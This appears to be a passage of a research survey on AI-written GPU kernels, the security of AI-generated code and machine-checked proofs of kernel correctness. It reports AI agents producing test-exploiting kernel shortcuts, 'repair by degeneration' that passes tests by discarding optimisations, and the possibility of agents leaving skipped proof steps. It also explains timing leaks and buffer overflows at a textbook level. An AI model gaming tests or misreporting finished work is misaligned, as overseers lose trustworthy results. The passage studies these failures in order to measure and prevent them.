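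The remaining two gained little speed. One replaced a calculated length with a constant, which fails if part of the data is empty, and ran at 1.1x. The other started a network's memory at zero instead of at random values and gained 2%. When the researchers asked for new kernels without showing the test inputs and sizes, none of the four shortcuts reappeared.

Four out of 453 is probably too low a count of wrong kernels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged eight more that used incorrect algebra but happened to stay within the tolerance, which would bring the total to 12, or 2.6%. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly over NaNs and other edge cases, and including those would raise the share to 10%. Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms, but someone looking for wrong kernels should check everything that either judge flags.

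### From single kernels to whole models

A kernel can be correct and faster than a good baseline but still make little difference to the program that uses it. If a part of the program takes a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If the new kernels replace code that takes 25% of a program's running time and are four times as fast, the whole program runs 1.23 times as fast. Even infinitely fast kernels could not make it more than 1.33 times as fast.

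*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much speed remains in whole models. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model architectures, including language models, image generators and a protein-structure model. The tasks are divided into basic operations, combined operations, layers and complete models. The baselines are the kernels that production software such as vLLM already uses, a much harder comparison than ordinary PyTorch.

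Five AI agents worked for a total of 6,900 hours on the 132 operations and layers used in 11 of the models. Four of the five achieved average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on individual tasks. The fifth, the small model from *Dr. Kernel*, produced kernels that were slower than the production kernels at every level.

The researchers then installed each agent's winning kernels in the 11 models and ran real requests. Each agent had two sets of winners, for 110 installations in total, and only 22 (20%) ran correctly without changes. After the researchers removed the kernels that caused failures, average speedups for whole models ranged from 0.96x to 1.25x. An object-detection model ran up to 2.2 times as fast, but language models stayed within 6% of their speed with production kernels, which experts have already tuned heavily.

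A team that chose between the agents by their speed on single kernels would also have picked the less reliable one. On layers, Claude Code and an agent called KDA each produced 20 correct kernels out of 21, with average speedups of 4.74x for Claude Code and 3.05x for KDA. But KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models after the faulty ones had been removed, and Claude Code's worked in only six. KDA uses the same Claude model with added steps for planning and review, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those steps.

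### Why parts that pass can fail together

The layers in FastKernels are built from smaller operations. When the agents' layer kernels ran on production versions of those operations, 71 were correct and at least as fast as the baseline. When each ran instead on the same agent's own lower-level kernels, 26 of the 71 (37%) gave wrong results, including 13 of the 18 from OpenAI's Codex.

This can happen partly because tests of single kernels allow some errors but give every kernel clean inputs. In FastKernels, a kernel passes if at least 99% of its outputs are within the tolerance, and the other 1% can be off by any amount. Suppose the next kernel multiplies a row of 4,096 of these outputs by a matrix. Every number it computes depends on the whole row, so about 41 bad values could enter each sum even though both kernels passed their own tests.

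Kernels can also rely on conflicting assumptions. One matrix multiplication in the audit of 2,638 kernels reuses its output memory, so a layer that called it twice and combined the results would get a wrong answer.

Kernels that pass their own tests can also fail inside a whole model. Of the kernels that Oliaro and colleagues removed from whole models and could diagnose, 86% either conflicted with PyTorch's compiler or crashed on shapes that the kernel tests had never produced. Some called C++ code that the compiler couldn't analyse, and others assumed a fixed batch size, although batch sizes on a server change constantly. These failures are easy to notice, but other models ran and produced useless output even though every kernel had passed its tests. An image generator produced only textures, and a video-game model produced NaNs.

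Speed tests also need realistic data. With random numbers as input, the sub-networks (experts) of a mixture-of-experts layer receive almost equal amounts of work, but real requests use some experts more than others. Random text isn't a good substitute for real requests either. In one model, only four of the 16 busiest experts were the same for both. A kernel tuned on random inputs may therefore be optimised for the wrong experts.

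Many of the failures that appear when layers and kernels run together are avoidable. Agents produced 80 correct and fast layers instead of 45 when they built the layers on their own finished lower-level kernels and the test ran both together. This test exposed conflicts between the two, so the agents could fix them.

### Repairs that pass by becoming slower

A model can pass a test that checks only correctness by giving up speed. In *CUDA Beaver*, Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 213 CUDA programs that failed to compile, crashed, gave wrong results or ran too slowly. Each model had up to five attempts at each repair. Some repairs replaced the optimised code with a simple, slow version that passed the tests, which the researchers call "repair by degeneration".

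The table gives the share of tasks solved when a repair also has to reach a minimum speed relative to a reference program.

| Minimum speed | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-Plus | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 33.0% | 13.5% |
| 0.1x | 37.5% | 31.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.7x | 30.0% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| 1x | 24.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| 1.5x | 15.5% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4's score drops by 18 percentage points at a threshold of only a tenth of the reference speed, while no other model's drops by more than two. About a third of the successful repairs that took more than one attempt were slower than the reference, with the share ranging from 9.1% to 56.2% across models.

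A team that sends a rejected kernel back to an AI model should time the repaired version again, since the fix may have removed the original speedup. A slow repair doesn't prove that the model removed an optimisation, though. If the original program didn't compile, there is no earlier speed to compare with, and its design may have been slow from the start. A slow but correct program may also be what someone needs while they look for a better fix.

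### Speedups that held up

Some gains remain even when the baseline is expert code. The mixture-of-experts kernel by Luo and colleagues ran 93 times as fast as PyTorch, but an expert kernel from the FlashInfer library was already 47 times as fast as PyTorch. In the official evaluation of a kernel contest at the MLSys 2026 conference, the AI-written kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's. The best entry in the track where people worked alongside agents reached 1.68 times.

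*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 kernels for Arm CPUs. The agents never saw the input sizes used for scoring, and any wrong output meant a score of zero. On an Arm server chip, the best agents' code averaged 2.74 times the speed of ncnn, a general library for running neural networks, and 1.95 times that of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. But against six kernels hand-tuned by Arm's engineers, the best agent's code reached only 0.70 times the speed. Agents' code was also far slower than expert code when it had to use SME2, a recent set of matrix instructions.

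Some of this speed carried over to whole programs. In a test that included Claude Fable 5.1, one of the more recent models in these studies, two language models processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast with agent-written kernels as with llama.cpp's fast mode. The results suggest that agents speed up code most when experts haven't fully tuned it.

The broadest correctness check on a fast GPU kernel comes from *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind FastKernels. The team had AI agents write attention kernels for NVIDIA's two latest generations of chips, Hopper and Blackwell. The test scenarios varied the number format, shape, masking and how the data were stored.

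| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with correct results | 182 of 182 | 154 of 154 |
| Scenarios not yet supported | 0 | 28 |
| Speed relative to FlashAttention-3 or FlashAttention-4 | 1.16x | 1.46x |
| Speed relative to the fastest available kernel | 1.10x | 1.07x |

The last row is the fairest measure because someone who wants speed would use the fastest existing kernel for each scenario. The advantage is small and uneven. The Hopper kernel matched or beat the best alternative in 121 of 182 scenarios, and the Blackwell kernel did so in 63 of the 124 that FlashAttention-4 also supports. Still, both kernels are correct and compete with some of the most carefully optimised code in the field.

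A person with systems expertise guided the agents with 162 messages, many of them questions about whether a measurement was sound or a claimed limit was real, but wrote no kernel code. An agent without such guidance reached only half the speed of FlashAttention-3, even though 312 of its 313 recorded versions passed the correctness tests. This comparison is based on only one run of each, and the guided agent had a head start from earlier work.

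The kernel had passed all 40 test scenarios and the agent considered it finished, but it was unclear whether the scenarios covered the ways people actually use the kernel. On a larger set of 58 cases, it gave wrong results in six. The agent fixed all six, and the kernel still averaged 1.10 times the speed of the expert version on the larger set.

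## How often is working AI-written code insecure?

Published estimates of how often AI-written code is insecure range from about 2% of the code snippets in ordinary chats to more than 85% of some agents' working patches in a test built from past security flaws. Most of the gap comes from the tasks the researchers chose and how they looked for flaws.

Functional tests miss security flaws because they check that code works on the inputs its developers expect, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark of web services, includes a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression and returns the result. Several languages have a function, often called eval, that runs any text as code. A calculator built on eval correctly answers 2 + 3 × 4 and any other sum a tester is likely to try, so testing more sums wouldn't reveal that it may also run a command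 that deletes files if somebody sends one.

### A password check that leaks the password

Suppose a service compares a caller's input with a secret 16-byte token. The obvious program compares the bytes in order and rejects the input at the first mismatch. It gives the right answer for every pair of tokens. It is also fast, because a random wrong guess fails at the first byte 255 times out of 256, so the program reads about one byte on average.

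A safer program always reads all 16 bytes, records any differences, and checks the result only at the end. For every input, it returns the same answer as the program that stops early, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. A search that keeps the fastest correct version will keep the one that stops early.

That version takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first bytes are right. An attacker can therefore try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes longest to reject, and move on to the second byte. Finding all 16 bytes of the token takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses. Without the timing information, there would be 256¹⁶ possible tokens to try, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

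Noise makes the attack harder in practice. Comparing one extra byte might take a nanosecond, while network delays vary by far more. Averaging *n* measurements shrinks the random error by a factor of √*n*, so if timings vary by 1,000 nanoseconds, it takes about a million measurements of each guess to reduce the error to one nanosecond. At 4,096 guesses, that is about four billion requests, which most services would notice. An attacker running a program on the same machine faces much less noise.

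*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet that wrote a password-checking function for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The function passed its functional tests but leaked information through its response time. Password checks are deliberately slow, so the secure version runs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one when an account has no usable password. The agent's function returned immediately for these accounts. The site therefore responded faster for them than for usernames that don't exist, so an attacker could tell that the accounts were real.

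An older case shows how a speed technique can cause a leak. In *ZeroLeak* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the AES encryption algorithm in C using precomputed tables, a classic way to speed it up. The secret key determines which table entries the program reads, and an attacker who shares the machine can sometimes infer those entries from their effect on the processor's cache. An analysis tool found leaks in 11 lines of the encryption code, and GPT-4 removed all of them when prompted.

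### Memory errors and missing checks

In C and C++, the programmer is responsible for using memory safely. An out-of-bounds access reads or writes past the end of an array, as the list-adding kernel would if its second list were too short. Writing there can change values the program relies on, including the address of the code it will run next. In a use after free, the program gives back a piece of memory but keeps using its address. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data an attacker supplied.

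Both errors are examples of undefined behaviour, the C and C++ standards' term for operations whose result the language doesn't define. Compilers may assume that undefined behaviour never happens in order to produce faster code, and this can remove a safety check. For example, a programmer might test whether *x* + 100 is less than *x* to detect signed integer overflow. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may treat the test as always false and delete it.

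Removing a check by hand has the same appeal and risk. Suppose a program copies a message into a 64-byte buffer, using the length stated in the message. Checking that the length is at most 64 takes one comparison. Without that check, the program still copies every valid message correctly and slightly faster, but a 200-byte message overwrites the 136 bytes of memory after the buffer.

A check can also fail because the program updates a value too early. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a past flaw in the compiler for Vyper, a language for blockchain programs. It appeared when a program built an array from its own elements, as in *a* = [*a*[0], *a*[1], *a*[2]]. The compiled code stored the array's new length before it copied the elements, so the bounds checks used the new length and allowed accesses they should have blocked. The fix was to copy the elements before storing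 the length. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that the project's functional tests all pass with the two steps in either order.

Rust prevents many of these errors. Every value in Rust has a single owner, and the compiler rejects code that uses a value after its owner has given it up (*Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs*, 2026). These rules forbid some low-level operations, so Rust has an "unsafe" keyword that allows them. The programmer is then responsible for safety instead of the compiler (*KaPilot*, 2026). *MISRust* (2026) found that 36 of the 69 C++ coding guidelines still relevant to Rust can be broken only in unsafe code. Programmers sometimes use unsafe code just to skip a bounds check for speed. A model told to speed up Rust code can do the same, giving up the protection that Rust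 was chosen for.

### Testing function and security on the same programs

The most useful benchmarks run functional and security tests on the same code. A security score means little unless the program also works, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities.

*CWEval* (2025) has 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Pass rates for the first five models it covered fell by around 30% when code had to be secure as well as functional. Newer models do much better on it. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, October 2026) reported that 84.7% of the programs written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked and 81.2% both worked and were secure. So about 4% of its working programs were insecure, compared with 29.2% for four smaller open models.

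BaxBench uses larger tasks. A model writes the back end of a web service, such as the calculator, and the researchers then attack it. Across 392 tasks and 11 models, they could exploit about half of the working programs. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) has since more than doubled the benchmark's size by having language models write new tasks and attacks.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, SusVibes, is harder still. Its projects average 236,000 lines of code, and its reference solutions average 175 lines. Each of the 186 tasks comes from a real Python project in which a person wrote a feature insecurely and someone later fixed it. The researchers remove the feature and ask an agent to write it again. The original human version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and the repaired version passes both. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0%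 of the tasks and secure working code for 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and adds newer agents. The table combines its results with those of Haynes, who also uses the company's data.

| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
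| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Agents' code has become more secure over the year, but a functional score is a poor guide to security. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have identical functional scores, yet GPT-5.5's code was secure more than twice as often.

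Endor Labs sells security tools for AI coding, so it has a reason to stress the remaining flaws, but its scoring rules are reasonable. It leaves tasks out of the score if their security tests demand details that nobody could guess. It also rejects solutions that an agent copied or remembered from the published fix. Compagna reports that rejecting these solutions lowered Opus 5's secure share from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) found no confirmed cases of GPT-6 Astra copying or remembering a fix. Excluding remembered fixes makes sense for estimating how an agent will do on new code, which has no published fix to remember.

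The hidden tests check only for the vulnerability the project once had, so an agent's patch could pass them and still contain a different one.

### Why the rates differ so much

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports the lowest rate. The researchers ran several scanners on 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# from DevGPT, a collection of developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. They checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, or about 2% of the snippets. This is probably an undercount, because many snippets were incomplete and wouldn't compile, and the researchers checked by hand only what a scanner had flagged.

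Some tests, at the other extreme, use tasks chosen to invite known mistakes. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of about 55% on 80 such tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. Each task can be completed securely or insecurely, and the prompts don't mention security. Veracode sells the code scanner that decides whether the code passes.

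The 55% figure depends largely on which flaws were tested. Models avoided SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, in 82% of cases, and weak cryptography in 86%. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, in only 15% of cases, and log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries, in 13%. Testing only the first two flaws would have produced an average of 84%, and testing only the last two would have produced 14%. The tests covered only Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, so the 55% also doesn't account for memory errors in C or C++.

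*Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) summarises a later Veracode report, in which the average was 56% and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. Veracode concludes that security has hardly improved in two years. SusVibes results rose steeply over 2026, so that conclusion holds for Veracode's short, unprompted tasks but not for agents working in real projects.

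| Source | What the researchers examined | How they found flaws | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* | 2,315 snippets from real chats | Scanners, then people | 2% |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Working programs by Sonnet 5.5, 119 short tasks | Security tests | 4% |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Working programs by four open models, same tasks | Security tests | 29% |
| Veracode | Code for 80 tasks that invite known flaws | Its own scanner | 45% |
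| *BaxBench* | Working web services by 11 models | Actual attacks | about 50% |
| Haynes | 156 working patches by Fable 5.1 | Tests from the original fix | 57% |

These rates can all be accurate. Suppose 5% of everyday snippets do something that could introduce a vulnerability, and a model gets 40% of those wrong. Then 2% of all snippets are vulnerable, but the rate would be 40% on a benchmark made up only of risky tasks. The low figure helps estimate how many flaws a large body of ordinary code contains, while the high figures are closer to the real risk for a login system or a program that reads files from strangers.

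### Memory safety in generated C, C++ and Rust

*LLM-CSEC* (2025) notes that researchers have studied AI-generated C and C++ less than other languages, even though both are especially prone to memory errors. Existing studies depend heavily on the tool used to find the errors.

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) checked 3,967 AI-written C++ programs with two methods. Sanitizers, which monitor programs as they run, flagged 614 (15%). ESBMC, a tool that searches mathematically for an input that makes a program fail within a limited number of steps, flagged 877 (22%). Only 106 programs failed both checks, so the share with a problem is 3% if a program must fail both and 35% if failing either is enough.

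Sanitizers miss errors that the test inputs don't trigger. ESBMC finds some of those, but its results are inconclusive for some programs, and it may report an overflow for an input that would never occur. Agreement between the two methods was also low on human-written code. The most common problems in the AI-written programs were integer overflows and writes past the end of a buffer.

An integer overflow can cause such a write. For example, a program might reserve 4 bytes for each of *n* items and calculate the total as a 32-bit number. If an attacker sets *n* to 1,073,741,825, the total should be 4,294,967,300, which is too large for 32 bits. It wraps around to 4, so the program reserves only 4 bytes before writing more than 4 billion bytes.

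*Decalage* (2026) shows that raw counts from such tools can mislead. ESBMC reported 123 violations in C++ code written by four small models, but 96 of them were in the tool's simplified versions of the C++ library. The remaining 27 were in the generated code, or 9% of the 293 functions checked.

*Broken by Default* (2026) reported a much higher figure, rating 55.8% of the generated code as vulnerable. It used the Z3 solver to look for inputs that trigger a fault, and found one for 1,055 flaws. The researchers tested seven of these flaws by running the code, and six corrupted memory. This is good evidence that many of the flaws are real, though the sample was small and the researchers selected it. Six industry scanners together flagged only 7.6% of the code.

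In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) gave small, older models 5,000 C tasks that involve common vulnerabilities in embedded software. Up to 49% of the results had security defects.

By contrast, *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) found that memory safety was among the best categories. The study, done for the security company IOActive, tested 27 models and coding tools on 730 prompts. Overall, 52.6% of the samples were fully secure, but the score was perfect for some memory errors, such as freeing the same memory twice. However, only 20 of the prompts concerned memory safety, and all the code was judged by automatic detectors. Given what solvers and sanitizers find in C++, it is more likely that the detectors missed errors than that the code had none.

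Flood also found vulnerabilities in 15.2% of Rust samples and 43.4% of Python samples. A lower rate for Rust is plausible, since Rust rules out some errors, but the report elsewhere gives 33.7% for Python. It also ranks StarCoder2, an old 15-billion-parameter model, above GPT-5.4. The score measures only security, so a model that writes less complete code may look safer.

None of these studies covers GPU kernels. The kernel audits measured wrong outputs and similar faults, so there is no comparable estimate of how many AI-written kernels an attacker could exploit.

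### Does security cost function?

Telling a model to write secure code can make the code reject valid input. In one CWEval task, a function has to store user-provided values in the header of a web response. Al Mamun and Uddin found that Qwen3-Coder-30B's function stored any value without checking it, so an attacker could insert a line break and add header lines. When the researchers included descriptions of relevant weaknesses in the prompt, the model's function blocked line breaks but also rejected language fields with more than one language code, such as "en-US, en;q=0.9", which browsers routinely send.

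The right answer is to reject line breaks and leave everything else alone. Al Mamun and Uddin's system, SecGent, produced this solution in four of five attempts. It looks up weaknesses relevant to the task, writes a functional test and a security test before any code exists, and accepts a repair only if it improves one test result without worsening the other. The table compares SecGent with plain prompting, weakness descriptions alone, and CodeGuarder, which adds examples of vulnerable and repaired code to the prompt.

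| Method | Open models: works | Open models: works and is secure | Sonnet 5.5: works | Sonnet 5.5: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.0% | 51.7% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| CodeGuarder | 60.1% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| Weakness descriptions | 69.5% | 61.9% | 89.6% | 86.6% |
| SecGent | 79.6% | 71.6% | 92.8% | 92.1% |

CodeGuarder made the open models' working code more secure but broke so many programs that the share that were both working and secure hardly changed. SecGent improved both function and security, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Testing for both seems to help. A general instruction to write secure code is less reliable, even with a strong agent. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave Claude Code a security-focused prompt on 48 tasks, its security score rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but its functional score fell from 94.2% to 88.8%.

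Zhao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on SusVibes. When the agent first had to list the weaknesses it should avoid, the share of tasks with working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%, while the share with solutions that were also secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%. That is about thirteen fewer working solutions and five more secure ones. When the agent was told exactly which weakness to avoid, it produced working code for 55.4% of the tasks but code that was also secure for only 15.1%, so knowing the name of a flaw evidently isn't enough to prevent it in a large codebase.

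Some specialised methods improve security mainly by making the model write less code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, tested four well-known techniques that retrain a model, steer its output or rewrite its prompt. On a task to create files containing random digits, the unmodified model's code worked but didn't check the folder name. With one of the techniques, the model deleted everything except the import lines and the function's name, so the code was secure but didn't do the task. When Dai and colleagues measured function and security together, many of the techniques cut the model's performance by more than half.

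Telling models to write secure code also leaves many flaws in place. In *SecureForge* (2026), more than 13% of the code that passed its unit tests was still vulnerable despite such instructions. The paper's method refines the instructions using examples of failures, which reduced weaknesses with little loss of function. Flood found that Anthropic's models gained 5.4 to 6.8 percentage points from security prompts and OpenAI's gained at most 1.2, while most locally run models got worse.

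### Does speed cost security?

Almost no studies have directly tested whether using AI to optimise code adds vulnerabilities. The studies of kernels and other optimised code measure speed and check whether outputs are correct, and the security studies rarely measure running time.

The closest evidence on whether optimising code for speed makes it less secure comes from Shukla and co-authors, as summarised in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026). A model repeatedly rewrote short programs, and security tended to get worse over the rounds, even when the prompts asked for secure code. This suggests that repeated rewriting is risky, but it doesn't separate the effect of optimising for speed from the effect of changing code many times.

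A search that rewards only speed and passing functional tests will tend to keep a version that drops a bounds check or stops comparing at the first wrong byte, so there is still good reason to expect security problems. How often this happens is unknown. A simple experiment would help estimate it by letting an agent speed up programs that pass both functional and security tests, with only the functional tests as feedback, and then rerunning the security tests.

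Secure code doesn't have to be much slower. Comparing all 16 bytes of a token adds a few nanoseconds, which nobody would notice in a login that takes milliseconds. If a loop adds 1,000 pairs of numbers, checking the lengths of the lists once before it starts protects every access inside it. Other protections can slow a program noticeably, such as encryption without secret-dependent tables on chips that have no special instructions for encryption. In BaxBench, secure solutions were 5.9% longer, but a program's length is a poor guide to its speed.

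### Do people write safer code?

Early research gave AI coding tools a bad reputation. In 2021 and 2022, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, complete 89 scenarios based on dangerous weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Khoury and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 21 small programs, and only five were secure at first. According to the study of 2,315 snippets, such scenarios produce high rates because they invite mistakes, and some of the prompts already contained vulnerable code. Neither figure shows how human programmers would have done on the same tasks.

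Perry and colleagues gave five short security tasks to 47 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant often wrote less secure code than those without, and Shafique and colleagues note that they were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The comparison was fair for its time, but it tested people using an early assistant, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

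Newer sources disagree on whether AI-written code is less secure than human code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), a position paper, cites recent studies in which AI-written code had more security problems. The study of real chats concluded that the two were about equally likely to contain vulnerabilities. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work with that tool, found that the flaws in thousands of AI-written C programs were the same kinds as in human code, such as buffer overflows and misused pointers.

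SusVibes can't show whether AI-written code is less secure than human-written code. Every task is a feature that a human developer originally wrote with a security flaw, so the original developers would score 0% on the security tests. The developers who later fixed the flaws would score 100%, but they knew what to look for. A fair comparison would need new developers to write the same features without that knowledge.

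In the best recent comparison, AI-written programs were typically as reliable as human-written ones and often more so. Shafique and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new C versions of ten standard Linux utilities, including grep and make, from their manuals. They then tested the new and existing versions with random and mutated inputs. The AI-written versions had fewer memory errors, such as buffer overflows, but were more likely to hang, for example in an infinite loop. A hang is also a security problem if an attacker can use it to take a service offline.

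This result applies to careful work, in which the researchers used separate agents for design, coding and review, wrote detailed instructions for them, and had a person settle unclear points in the manuals. The model had probably seen the original programs in training, although the researchers noticed no obvious similarities in the code. Testing with random inputs reveals crashes and hangs but not timing leaks or missing permission checks. Agents do much worse when they have to add a feature to existing code. In a memory-safety benchmark that Shafique and colleagues cite, the best agent's patch was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

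## What can be proved about fast code, and what does a proof leave out?

A formal proof covers every input its assumptions allow, not just the inputs somebody tested. By November 2026, AI agents could prove that many GPU kernels have no data races and compute the same mathematical function as their PyTorch reference. Most of these proofs ignore rounding, and some don't establish that a kernel accesses only its own memory. Proofs about ordinary software have also become much cheaper to produce, but the largest project so far mostly proved that programs don't crash, a much weaker result than proving that they work correctly.

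### What an equivalence proof states

An equivalence proof establishes that an optimised kernel gives the reference's output on every permitted input. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, describe a system whose AI agents write such proofs. In simplified form, the statement they prove is:

for every permitted input *x* and every memory state σ that contains *x*, the kernel started from σ finishes without a fault and outputs *S*(*x*)

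Here *S* is the function the reference computes. The task specifies which inputs are permitted, such as all pairs of matrices of a given size. A fault is an operation with no defined result, such as reading a memory cell that holds nothing. A kernel therefore fails if it never finishes or if it crashes on a single rare input.

A proof that covers every memory state rules out some of the exploits that pass benchmarks. A kernel that does nothing and relies on the reference's leftover answer is correct only if memory already holds that answer. A kernel that stores an old output and returns it later has the same problem.

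A proof also covers inputs that no tester would think of. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a kernel could compute softmax correctly unless the input contains certain hidden values, which trigger other code. Random tests would almost never hit those values, but no valid equivalence proof could exist for that kernel.

### Why a wrong proof does little harm

An AI model can write a proof nobody reads because a program called a proof checker verifies every step. Take the kernel that adds two lists, with 256 threads per block. Thread *t* of block *b* writes entry 256*b* + *t*. Suppose thread *t*′ of block *b*′ writes the same entry. Then

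256(*b* − *b*′) = *t*′ − *t*

The right-hand side lies between −255 and 255, and the only multiple of 256 in that range is 0. So *b* = *b*′ and *t* = *t*′, which means no two threads write the same entry, however many blocks there are. If the kernel used 128*b* + *t* by mistake, thread 128 of block 0 and thread 0 of block 1 would both write entry 128. A model could still write something that looked like a proof, but the checker would reject it.

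Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine closely.

This argument depends on closing some loopholes. Proof languages let a writer skip a step and return to it later, and an agent could leave the gap in place. Zhang and colleagues accept a proof only if it has no skipped steps and uses only the standard axioms of Lean, the proof language they use. Martínez and Sorensen scan their agents' proofs for skipped steps, but their project still contains a few, about which parts of the GPU can see which memory.

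Some verifiers also lack a small proof checker. VerCors, which several kernel projects use, turns annotated code into logical formulas and passes them through other software to the Z3 solver. Users have to trust all of this software, and Martínez and Sorensen note that solvers and even proof checkers have had bugs that made them accept false results. Trusting these tools is still safer than trusting each new kernel, since many people use the same few tools and look for their bugs.

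### How LARK proves a kernel

LARK's worked example is an AI-written kernel that multiplies two fp16 matrices, *A* and *B*. It has about 300 lines of PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA chips. The kernel cuts the matrices into 16 slabs along their shared dimension, so that

*AB* = *A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₂*B*₂ + … + *A*₁₆*B*₁₆

For each slab, a block of 32 threads copies numbers into shared memory, multiplies them on the Tensor Cores and adds the product to a running total. The next slab's numbers then overwrite the same shared memory.

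The faulty version is missing one barrier at the end of the loop. A fast thread can start copying slab 2 while a slower thread is still reading slab 1, and the total then includes wrong numbers. Tests can miss this if every thread happens to finish reading in time, which PTX doesn't guarantee.

LARK starts with a model of the GPU in Lean, which the researchers finalized before they saw any kernel. The model describes the memory, each thread's registers and the effect of each instruction. The researchers compared every instruction's definition with a real GPU on random numbers and found a mistake in one, which had *e*ˣ where the chip computes 2ˣ.

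A conventional program, not an AI, then translates the kernel into this model. To guard against misreading, LARK turns the translation back into PTX and requires the result to match the original byte for byte.

The race check comes next. Barriers divide the run into phases. For each phase, let *W*(*i*) be the memory cells that thread *i* writes and *R*(*i*) the cells it reads. For any two different threads *i* and *j*, LARK has to prove that

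*W*(*i*) ∩ *W*(*j*) = ∅ and *W*(*i*) ∩ *R*(*j*) = ∅

The proof must show that no thread writes a cell that another thread reads or writes in the same phase. Without the barrier, reading slab 1 and copying slab 2 belong to the same phase and use the same cells, so the proof fails. LARK reports two threads and the cell where they collide, which indicates where the barrier belongs. With the barrier, the two steps are in different phases and the proof succeeds.

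Proving that no two threads interfere within a phase also makes the rest of the proof manageable. Even 32 threads taking only two steps each could interleave in about 3 × 10⁷⁹ ways, but without interference every order gives the same result, so the proof can treat the threads as if they ran one after another.

An AI agent then splits the long list of instructions into segments. In the example, twelve instructions that load and multiply become a short loop that runs four times, inside a main loop that runs sixteen times. The agent may get this wrong, so Lean checks a proof that the segmented version does exactly what the original does.

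Finally, agents prove that each segment matches the mathematics. They use induction for the main loop. The running total is 0 before the first slab. If it equals *A*₁*B*₁ + … + *A*ⱼ*B*ⱼ after *j* slabs, it equals that sum plus *A*ⱼ₊₁*B*ⱼ₊₁ after the next. After 16 passes the total is therefore *AB*. In a test on FlashAttention, proving the whole kernel without segments used 29% more input tokens because the agent had to prove the same loop body repeatedly.

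### LARK's results

| Kernels | Model writing the proofs | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single operations, in PTX | GLM 5.3 | 10 |
| The same operations, in CUDA | GLM 5.3 | 9 |
| The same operations, in AMD's HIP | GLM 5.3 | 10 |
| 5 fused operations, in PTX | Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| The same fused operations | GLM 5.3 | 1 |
| 10 adapted production kernels | GLM 5.3 or Opus 5.5 | 9 |

Two weaker models proved only 3 of the 12 single operations in each language. Each failed run on a single operation ended when the agent gave up or ran out of attempts or budget, so these failures don't suggest that the kernels were faulty. A rejection from LARK is therefore evidence of a faulty kernel only if it comes with a counterexample.

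Zhang and colleagues also made 42 small changes that each made a proved kernel incorrect, and LARK rejected all of them. By the formula for a run of passes, this makes it unlikely that more than about 7% of such errors would get through. Lean's check of the proofs is a better reason for confidence, but this experiment also tests the parts that Lean can't check, such as the GPU model.

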